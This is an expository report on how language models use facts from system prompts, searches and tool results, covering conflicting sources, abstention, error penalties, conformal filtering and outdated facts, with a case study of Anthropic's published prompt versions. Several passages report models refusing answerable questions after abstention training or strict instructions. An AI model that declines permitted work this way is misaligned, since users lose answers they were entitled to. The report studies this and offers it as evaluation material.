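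In a long system prompt, a fact can also be far from the question. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated biology text between a false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the share of false answers by as much as 64 percentage points in one Pythia model and lowered it by as much as 39 points in a Ministral model. Pythia models usually followed the false statement least when it was in the middle of true statements about other capitals. In one case, they followed it 8% of the time in the middle and 30% at the beginning. No single position is best for every model, so an operator has to test the prompt with the model that will use it.

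Retrieved text often reaches a model as a tool result, a message containing the output of a program the model has called. This format might give the text extra authority. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an invented item and supplied a wrong code. When the prompt included advance notice of the records, the model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from a tool result and in all 60 when it came from ordinary text. The model therefore didn't need the tool format to accept the code, though it had no memory of these items that could contradict the text.

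An earlier experiment in the same series labeled the tool result as unchecked and added other details. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 without these changes. It accepted the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. In a separate run, the model had a reliable tool for checking the code, and it used the tool and answered correctly every time.

A fixed text may have an advantage because it is in the prompt before the model answers. Ni tested correct notes on questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. A bare correct note led to the right answer in 80% of cases the model had got wrong. When the conversation already contained the model's wrong answer and reasoning, the figure was 23%. Adding a true explanation raised it to 71%. A search that runs only after the model has made a mistake may therefore need to return a convincing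 passage, not just the right fact.

Errors can also persist after the model accepts them. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) examined 46 cases in which a user had talked Llama 3.2 3B into a false answer. The model later answered correctly in 16 cases when the conversation stayed in its context, and in 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable.

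### When two supplied texts disagree

A system prompt and a search can give the model conflicting answers. For example, a shop's system prompt might set a 14-day limit on returns while a search finds an old page that allows 30 days. None of these studies tests exactly this conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest, with a benchmark for conflicts between an agent's stored memory and its skill files. Most other tests put two similar documents side by side.

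Source labels can affect which of two conflicting documents a model relies on. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or thing, so the models couldn't choose from memory. They showed each pair in both orders. All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information marked as having none. Most favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users.

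But a model could come to prefer a claim from a less credible source if the claim was repeated. This is a particular risk for a fixed text because it normally states each fact once, while a search may return several pages that copy the same outdated policy. Removing duplicates would help. Training might also help, as the team's fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The shop can't count on the model to point out the disagreement. Schuster and colleagues added "Can't be answered" as an option when nothing in the prompt settled the question. Llama 3.1 8B gave that option an average probability of 1.5%, while Qwen 2.5 32B gave it 59%.

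Dates can help the model choose between conflicting texts, but only if it uses the right date. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. In one pair, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with Columbus and the newer one with Boston. Each version came with the date an editor had revised the page and the date software had collected it. Only the revision date shows which text is newer, since software can collect the older version after the newer one.

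The team asked about a particular day and labeled either the older or the newer version of a page as collected on that day. The other version was dated one day later, and everything else stayed the same. Across five open models and 595 pages, accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version had the matching date. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date made little difference on a separate set of 128 pages, where accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points.

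GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so the problem may mainly affect cheaper models. Letting one Qwen model reason before answering cut the loss from 30 points to 11. Collection dates did help the open models when the dates matched the right version to the question. On questions about the earlier day, accuracy was 14 to 25 points higher with collection dates than without them. An operator who uses such a model should therefore include the date a policy took effect and leave out the date software fetched the page.

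Retrieval can reduce these conflicts by leaving out the wrong version. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) tested models on facts that had changed over time, and retrieval consistently did better than putting all the text in the prompt because it filtered out irrelevant material. Both methods still handled outdated facts poorly, and sometimes did worse than giving the model no text.

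A model's memory from training can also affect which of two conflicting sources it follows. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), models choosing between such sources were most accurate when they already knew the right answer in both languages tested. If a fact has changed since training, memory would presumably favor the old version. The outdated page and the model's memory would then both contradict a new line in the system prompt, so it is safer for software to remove superseded pages before the model sees them.

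## What the model does when no source holds the answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the shop delivers to Norway. The system prompt doesn't mention foreign deliveries, a search finds nothing about them, and the model learned nothing about this shop in training. The model should say it doesn't know, and perhaps give a phone number to call. Supplied facts reduce errors on the questions they cover. On other questions, the model may make up answers as often as it would without those facts, or even more often because having them makes it more willing to answer.

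The overall rate of false answers combines the two kinds of question:

P(false) = coverage × P(false, if covered) + (1 − coverage) × P(false, if not covered)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a background text covers 90% of the questions users ask. Without the text, the model gives false answers to 20% of the covered questions and 30% of the rest, or 21% overall. With it, the model gives false answers to 3% of the covered questions and 60% of the rest, or 8.7% overall. The text is well worth including, but more than two-thirds of the remaining false answers are to questions it doesn't cover. An operator who tested the model only on covered questions would measure a 3% error rate and miss most of the false answers.

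### When a text is enough to answer from

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage for a single question. A text is sufficient context if it supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated text can still be sufficient.

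Relevant passages often don't contain enough information to answer the question. In one set of questions that need several facts, a model classified the supplied passages as insufficient in 55% of cases. Its classifications matched human labels in 93% of test cases. When the passages were insufficient, models from 2024 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

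But models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap in the text from memory. Blocking every answer from insufficient context would therefore remove many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own confidence, and blocked answers with a low combined score. With this method, the share of correct answers among those not blocked rose by 2% to 10%.

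### Telling the model where the text ends

The writer of a fixed text knows what it contains and can state where it ends. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt published in November, lists the company's products and then adds, "Claude's product knowledge ends here". It tells the model to send people to Anthropic's website for anything else.

An end marker can mean either that the model knows nothing more or that nothing more exists. If a customer asks whether a shop sells a toaster that isn't on the list, the model should answer "I don't know" if the marker is "This is all you know about our products" and "No" if it is "These are all the products we sell".

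*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave models the same facts under both rules, and under a mixed rule that declared only some kinds of fact complete. The mixed rule was the hardest. When a fact was missing from a complete category, and so was false, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered correctly 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57%. Both were right every time when the category was incomplete. They erred toward "unknown", which is safe but withholds an answer that the prompt supports. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right, but Llama 4 Scout scored 5% on complete categories and 52% on incomplete ones, so an operator can't assume that a model will follow an end marker.

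A one-sentence instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims when the supplied text doesn't hold the answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, put short reference texts in the system prompt and asked three-part questions that the texts covered fully or in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When an added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, although Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the covered parts. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, and it didn't check whether the unsupported claims were false.

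The remaining errors were harder to notice. The models overstated the text, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a requirement for all programmes. Similarly, a shop's assistant could promise to accept all returns when the policy accepts only most of them. With Claude Haiku as the judge, 2% of Haiku's answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim. With the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the figures were 17% and 19%.

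The instruction can also make a model decline questions it could answer correctly from memory. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with a similar instruction declined in all 147 trials when it received true but irrelevant passages. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. For a shop, this matters little for opening hours, which the model can't know, but more for general questions such as how to descale a kettle. The instruction protects against missing facts but not false ones. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and small models that abstained well when evidence was missing did not do so here.

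A long fixed text can also make a model more likely to invent answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database so that he could ask about people, things and details he knew were absent. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open models invented answers to 1.2% of these questions, and the median model to about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers at least 10% of the time, and one model's rate rose from 7% to 70%. Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts that a single document contained, but invented answers to 53% of the questions about absent ones. A model's ability to find facts in a long prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether it will invent an answer when the fact is absent. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may invent less.

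### What an empty search result means

When a search finds nothing, the model can treat that as a signal not to answer from memory. Under Anthropic's November prompt, for example, the model must not give a dose of a children's medicine from memory if it can't search or can't find the product's label.

Many search systems never signal that they found no answer, because they rank passages by similarity and return the top five, however poor the match. The developer has to set a minimum score or add a check that the passages contain enough information to answer the question. An empty result can mean that the collection lacks the fact or that the search missed it, so the model can justifiably say "I couldn't find that", but not "No".

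Irrelevant passages can still help a model notice a gap. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, searched pages about the video game Minecraft from before April 2025 and asked 300 questions about later additions. One concerned copper horse armor, when the older pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Across 27 models, some of them tested both with and without reasoning, the average results were:

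| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing, on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on 700 answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The first search improved both figures. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. The two results may not conflict, because Joren and colleagues' figures include questions that retrieval had made answerable, and a model should abstain less on those. The models and prompts also differed.

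Letting the model search again lowered honest abstention by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. In one case, a model first abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Passages like this, which cover a similar subject but lack the answer, seem particularly risky. In *CLADE* (2026), three small models answering biomedical questions abstained 13.8 points less often when a passage named the broader family of the answer than when it named neither the answer nor its family.

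Thakur and colleagues also counted a failure that simple scoring would miss. Some models treated an incomplete collection as complete and denied that copper horse armor existed. A shop's chatbot could likewise tell a customer that the kettle they own doesn't exist because it was released only last week. Training a model to abstain also led it to decline answerable questions, a problem seen with refusals learned in fine-tuning. One model trained this way admitted ignorance on 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

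### How much a wrong answer should cost

Whether abstaining more is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. System B answers 75 and gets 72 right and 3 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with one point lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
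| System A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| System B | 72 | 3 | 25 | 72 | 69 |

A gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, while B gets 72 right and 3 wrong. If each error loses k points, A scores 80 − 20k and B scores 72 − 3k. A scores higher if errors aren't penalized, but B scores higher once the penalty exceeds 8/17 of a point, or about 0.47. If A does as well as B on the questions that B answers, 8 of A's 25 extra answers are right and 17 are wrong.

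The penalty k also determines when a system should answer. If it has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average and declining scores zero. It should answer only when p is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 80% for a four-point penalty. A shop might accept the lower threshold for questions about kettle colors, but probably not for questions about electrical safety.

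### Eighteen questions that the collection couldn't answer

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied a four-point penalty to commercial retrieval systems from CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI (running GPT-5.4) and Google (running Gemini 3 Flash). All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

The team collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, gave every system the same documents, and asked each question three times. A check then showed that 18 of the documents lacked the answer. The team hadn't planted these gaps but kept them as a test, which gave 54 trials per system. Any answer to a gap question counted as a violation, even if it was true, because the model must have taken it from memory.

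| | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, among questions answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Declined, among all questions | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Answered, among gap trials | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |
| Answered falsely, among gap trials | 11% | 37% | 6% |
| Average score per question | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |

The systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but differed greatly in when they declined. (One passage in the paper gives the range of violation rates as 0–98%, but the lowest measured rate was 16.7%.) The fourth row, derived from the paper's counts, shows how many answers were factual hallucinations. Google's system answered 53 of the 54 gap trials, and 33 of those answers were true. Its memory would be much less useful for questions about a shop's private documents, so more of its answers would probably be false, though the study didn't test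 this.

Google's system reported finding passages for practically every question, and it declined 4 times in 3,000 by one of the paper's counts and twice by another. CustomGPT.ai's system declined 289 questions that its documents could answer, about one in ten, and returned no citations in 258 of those cases. From this, Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the system declines when its search finds nothing. That is plausible, but a refusal may lack citations even when the search found passages, because it makes no claims that need them.

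CustomGPT.ai employees wrote the study, but this is less of a concern because their product came last of the three on the main score. It had the lowest violation rate, but the difference from OpenAI's was only one question out of 18. The OpenAI and Google systems had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, and CustomGPT.ai's did not. Google's system answered anyway, so the instruction that worked so well in Mohammadi's pilot won't work everywhere. Since each product used a different model, the study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the search.

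OpenAI's system ranked first at every penalty from one point to nine. At nine points, CustomGPT.ai's system overtook Google's, but only because true answers from memory counted as errors. If they had counted as correct, Google's would have stayed ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.66. An operator who cares only about false statements could therefore choose differently from one who needs every answer to come from the documents.

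### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

Instead of accepting or blocking a whole answer, software can remove the claims most likely to be false. Conformal filtering does this with a guarantee about the result:

1. The operator collects n example questions, has the model answer them, splits the answers into single claims and checks each one.
2. A scoring program rates how well the reference text supports each claim.
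3. For each example, the software finds the lowest cutoff at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. It sorts these cutoffs and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the operator will accept.
5. For each new answer, it keeps only the claims that score above the chosen cutoff.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the software picks the 90th lowest cutoff. If the new question is like the examples, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen one:

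P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee depends on exchangeability: the new question and the examples could be swapped without changing the probabilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, broke this condition in two ways. When they set the cutoff using claims from GPT-4 and then filtered a different model's answers, the share of answers with only true claims could fall below the promised level, most severely on math problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the examples restored the promised level, but it also made the cutoff stricter, which left many more answers empty.

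An empty answer counts as true, so a filter can meet its target by deleting everything. In the Wisconsin experiments, this was considered a failure because the reference text always contained what the model needed. An empty answer would be the right result for the customer who asks about Norway, and the shop could replace it with "I don't know". But if the shop sets its cutoff using only questions that its text covers, her question isn't exchangeable with those questions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

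## When the facts go out of date

A text can also contain an answer that used to be right, such as the 9:00 opening time that the shop never updated. To fix this, somebody has to notice the change, and the correction then has to reach the model's answers. Fixed text, retrieval and training differ in who notices the change and how long the correction takes.

### How fast a text goes stale

Suppose a fact changes at an average rate of r times a month. If nobody has checked it for t months, the chance that it is out of date is

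P(stale) = 1 − exp(−rt)

At a rate of 2% a month, a fact that nobody has checked for six months has an 11% chance of being out of date. A system prompt usually contains many facts. With 40 unchecked facts, the owner should expect about 4.5 to be wrong after six months. The chance that at least one is wrong passes 50% after 26 days and reaches 1 − exp(−4.8), or 99%, after six months.

Regular reviews greatly reduce the number of outdated facts. If the owner reviews all 40 facts every six months, an average of 2.3 are out of date at any given time. With monthly reviews, the average falls to 0.4.

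The formula assumes that facts change independently and at the same rate. But when a shop moves, its address, phone number and parking advice change on the same day. Such linked changes leave the expected number of stale facts at 4.5 but raise the chance that the whole text is correct above 1%. Rates also vary widely, since a shop's special offers may change every week while the year it opened never changes.

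### Four ways to correct a fact

| Where the fact is | Who has to notice the change | How the correction arrives |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever maintains the prompt | With the next conversation after an edit |
| Search index | The owner of the document | With the next indexing run |
| Live web | Whoever publishes the page | When the model searches and finds the new page |
| Weights | The model's developer | With a new model |

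Editing the prompt is the fastest way to update a fact once somebody has noticed the change, and it requires little more than rebuilding the cache. But one person or team has to keep track of every fact in the prompt.

Refreshing the index every night adds a delay of 12 hours on average, which is trivial if the change has gone unnoticed for months. The larger problem is that the software indexes whatever is in the collection. If the owner uploads a new returns policy but forgets to delete the old one, both will stay in the index after every refresh.

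With live search, many people share the work of keeping facts up to date. When the bakery next door changes its hours, it updates its own website, and the shop's owner never needs to know. But the operator then depends on other people's pages, and on the model searching when it needs to.

Retraining is by far the slowest way to update a model's facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2025, but its first published prompt is dated October 15, so its knowledge was already eight and a half months behind. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff at the end of June 2026, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give its launch date as September 1, a gap of two months. If facts go out of date at 2% a month, about 16% of those in Haiku's weights would have been out of date at the start, compared with 4% for Fable.

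The gap then grows, because most companies don't change a model's weights after release, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. By November 2026, Haiku 4.5 was 21 months behind, and the same formula gives 34%.

A correction can also fail even when it reaches the model. The model may treat a short line in its prompt as unreliable, and a model that learned the old fact through distillation may be especially resistant to new text that contradicts it.

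### Six versions of one prompt

Anthropic publishes old versions of the system prompts for its apps, so anyone can measure how long a statement stayed in place. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) has six versions, dated from October 15, 2025, to November 9, 2026. The latest supplies several facts that age in different ways:

- Donald Trump won the 2024 election and is the current US president.
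- Anthropic's newest models are Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.
- An eating disorder helpline, NEDA, has closed, so Claude should suggest a different one.
- Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 and restored it in July.

The lines about the election are the same in all six versions. The election result can't change, but "current president" will become false one day, and that line has no expiry date. The suspension notice does include a warning that "things may have developed" and an instruction to check for newer information.

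The list of models went out of date quickly. In January 2026, it named Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the newest. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) show that a newer model was out by February 5, but Haiku's list didn't change until October 7. The table compares this delay with others in the two sets of prompts.

| Problem | Date of the newer fact | Date of the correction | Delay |
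|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5's prompt had an old list of newest models | February 5 | October 7 | 244 days |
| Opus 4.6's prompt called Opus 4.6 the most advanced model | April 16 | October 30 | 197 days |
| Haiku 4.5's prompt didn't mention the suspension | June 12 | October 7 | 117 days |
| Haiku 4.5's prompt didn't mention the closed helpline | February 5 or earlier | October 7 | 244 days or more |

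The January list was in place for 262 days and fully correct for the first 18. Over the 262 days, the newest Opus went from 4.5 to 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Five changes in less than nine months is about 0.58 changes a month. At that rate, a statement about the newest Opus had a 44% chance of being wrong after one month. The Haiku entry was still correct in September.

Although Anthropic knew about its own new models, it put correct lists only in their prompts and left old lists in the prompts of earlier models. When Opus 4.7 arrived on April 16, Anthropic described it in its prompt as "the most advanced and intelligent model", while the published prompt for Opus 4.6 still contained the same description of Opus 4.6. Users who switched between the two could have got contradictory answers, even though each answer was consistent with that model's prompt.

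The suspension notice spread unevenly too. Willison (2026) quoted it from the Opus 5 prompt on August 9, two months before it appeared in the Haiku 4.5 prompt. The November prompt for Opus 4.6 still doesn't include it, although that model's cutoff is May 2025.

The helpline is the most serious of these cases. Web pages from before the closure probably still recommend it, so a model could easily give the old advice to someone who needs help. Opus 4.6's prompt had the correction in February, eight months before Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic's handling of older prompts seems to have improved since then, because both sets mentioned Fable 5.2 on the same day in November.

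Some of the edits made statements less likely to go out of date. The prompt for Haiku 4.5 called it "the fastest model for quick questions" until October 7, and "a fast model" from October 23. In 2025 the prompt said there were no other Anthropic products. The January version instead said that product details might have changed since the last edit. The prompt for Opus 4.6 now calls it the most advanced model in the Claude 4.6 family, and the release of a later family would not make that false.

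### What the published prompts don't show

The pages record only what Anthropic published, so they don't show how the models answered. A user with web search on could have received a correct list of models all along. The published text is also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, questioned Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt and concluded that Anthropic leaves out crucial portions.

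On September 2, Willison wrote that Haiku 4.5's page had prompts from October 2025 and January 2026. The page now also has one from November 2025, which he may have left out or Anthropic may have added later. Either way, his post supports the main finding, because the January prompt was still the latest on the page that day.

These pages don't show whether Anthropic used the prompts in training, so they are evidence only about fixed context in use. They can't show whether training with such a text makes a model better or worse at accepting an update.

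The updates also apply only to Anthropic's own apps. A shop that builds a chatbot on Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's API doesn't get the corrected helpline or the suspension notice unless it adds them itself.

### From a cutoff date to a search

In the summer of 2024, France called a snap election. Claude's training data ended in April, so the model couldn't give accurate information about the new timing. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) says the company responded by stating the model's knowledge cutoff in the system prompt and in a banner shown to users. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published that October, says more generally that Anthropic doesn't train its models often enough for them to provide real-time information about elections.

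Anthropic could have added the new French election dates to the prompt, but that would have corrected only answers about that election. A cutoff date lets the model treat anything it learned in training as possibly outdated, including facts changed by events Anthropic didn't anticipate. But it doesn't supply the current facts, so the user still has to look them up elsewhere.

A cutoff date is much more useful if the prompt also gives today's date. The system message in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation includes the lines "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". From these, the model can calculate that its knowledge is about seven months old. But a developer who copies the example without updating the second line tells the model that it is still July 2024. In December 2026, this would make a three-year gap look like seven months. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*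 suggests a prompt for the later Llama 4 that gives a cutoff of August 2024.

If the prompt doesn't include the current date, the model has to guess it. A developer can check which year the model assumes by using prompts like those in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which give a month and weekday and leave the model to fill in the year.

In Anthropic's apps, software inserts the current date when a conversation starts, so nobody has to remember to update it. Willison notes that the date comes near the end of Fable 5.1's prompt, which lets Anthropic cache everything before it. A shop's software could similarly insert its opening hours from the database that supplies its website. The hours would still be in every prompt, but the owner would have only one copy to correct.

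By 2026, Anthropic was relying more on search. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with more than 600 questions about the US midterms (over 200 prompts, each in three variations). Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, so they answered roughly 50 and 30 questions, respectively, without searching.

The test measured whether the models searched, not whether their answers were correct. The published examples all mention the 2026 midterms, so the questions may also have made the need for a search unusually obvious. A question such as "Who is my senator?" gives less hint that the answer may have changed, so a model may skip the search, as the agent that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested often did.

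Anthropic also shows a banner that sends American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information on registration and polling places. The company only has to maintain a link, while another organization keeps the facts up to date.

### Denying that something happened

If a user mentions that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, a model whose training data ends in January 2025 could confirm this, say it can't know, or deny it. Denying it is a factual hallucination. Saying it can't know is honest, but not very helpful if the operator could have supplied the fact.

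Haiku 4.5's prompt has a general rule that, without search, the model should avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after its cutoff. The suspension notice is an exception, with an instruction to confirm the event and an explicit reminder not to deny it. Anthropic evidently thought the model might otherwise deny the event.

A model's training data may include an event even if its answers deny any knowledge of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a model whose answers denied knowledge of any events from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff. The paper also warns that a model's real cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. Asking a model what it knows is therefore a poor way to decide which facts to put in its prompt.

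None of the work discussed here measures how often current models deny true recent events, or how much a cutoff line reduces this. The evidence is better on how models handle reversed advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked 12 models about medical recommendations that had changed. All 12 scored at or near the maximum on changes from years before training. On recent changes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, GPT-4o 76% and Llama 3.1 8B 64%. The drop was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models, though the recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

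### Searches that return old documents

Retrieval can make a correct model wrong by supplying an outdated document, even though it is supposed to fix the problem of outdated facts. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals from medicine, law, software and platform policies, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent on deferring to federal agencies. They first asked the model questions about these reversals without giving it any text. For the questions it answered correctly, they then added a document supporting the old answer and counted how often the model changed its answer.

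Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. With an instruction to follow the document, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. This creates a trade-off for operators, because a similar instruction to answer only from the supplied material can greatly reduce invented answers when the material has gaps.

Outdated documents misled stronger models too. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right on its own. Models were misled least often on software questions, at rates of 17% to 35% in four open models. When the document was current, the same four models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

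These rates don't show how often retrieval does harm in practice, because the team chose an outdated document for every question. A real search might return the current version or both. The tests used retrieved documents, but an outdated line in a system prompt could have a similar effect and would be there in every conversation.

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers from a working financial chatbot in South Korea and flagged 960 of them (42%) as errors. The errors included hallucinations, poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot, answers that needed trimming, and answers based on outdated reference documents.

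Domain experts then examined 434 of the errors and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. From this, Cho and colleagues estimate that 21.9% of answers contained a hallucination. Other kinds of error would account for about another 20% of answers. The paper doesn't separately count errors caused by outdated documents, so their share of that 20% is unknown and may be small.

The study defines a hallucination as a failure to stick to the retrieved text, so an answer that accurately repeats an old interest rate counts as a different kind of error. An operator who tracked only hallucinations could eliminate them and still give out old interest rates.

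### Labels that help

Adding a date to a document, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. In a test on 50 of their reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document, the question and the answer options the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document's advice still applied on one date but not on the other, yet the models' answers changed only a little.

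But if the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence, and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results by relevance, date, and signs that a newer document had replaced them. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but most of the problem remained.

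Somebody has to notice that a policy has ended before they can add the label that worked best, "this policy ended on March 1." At that point, it is usually simpler to delete the old policy. An end date is worth adding if customers may ask about the past, such as whether the old policy covers a kettle bought in February.

A review date can go in from the start. To keep the chance that a fact is out of date below a limit p, somebody has to check it at least every

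t = −ln(1 − p) / r

months. With a limit of 5%, a fact that changes at 2% a month needs a check every 11 weeks or so. A statement about Anthropic's newest Opus would have needed one every three days. A fact like that shouldn't be in a text that people edit by hand, and a link or an instruction to search would serve better.

For the shop, a line in the system prompt might read: "Since March 1, 2026, the shop has opened at 10:00. Last checked November 1, 2026; check again by January 15, 2027. For holiday hours, search the shop's website." The March date shows the model that an older page listing 9:00 is out of date. The instruction to search covers changes the owner hasn't yet added to the prompt.

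The review date is mainly for the owner. Dates alone had so little effect on the models that the chatbot can't be relied on to notice when a line is overdue. Ordinary software can reliably check the date, send the owner a reminder, and remove the line from the prompt if nobody responds. The chatbot would then have to tell customers that it doesn't know the hours, which is annoying but won't send anyone to the business when it's closed.
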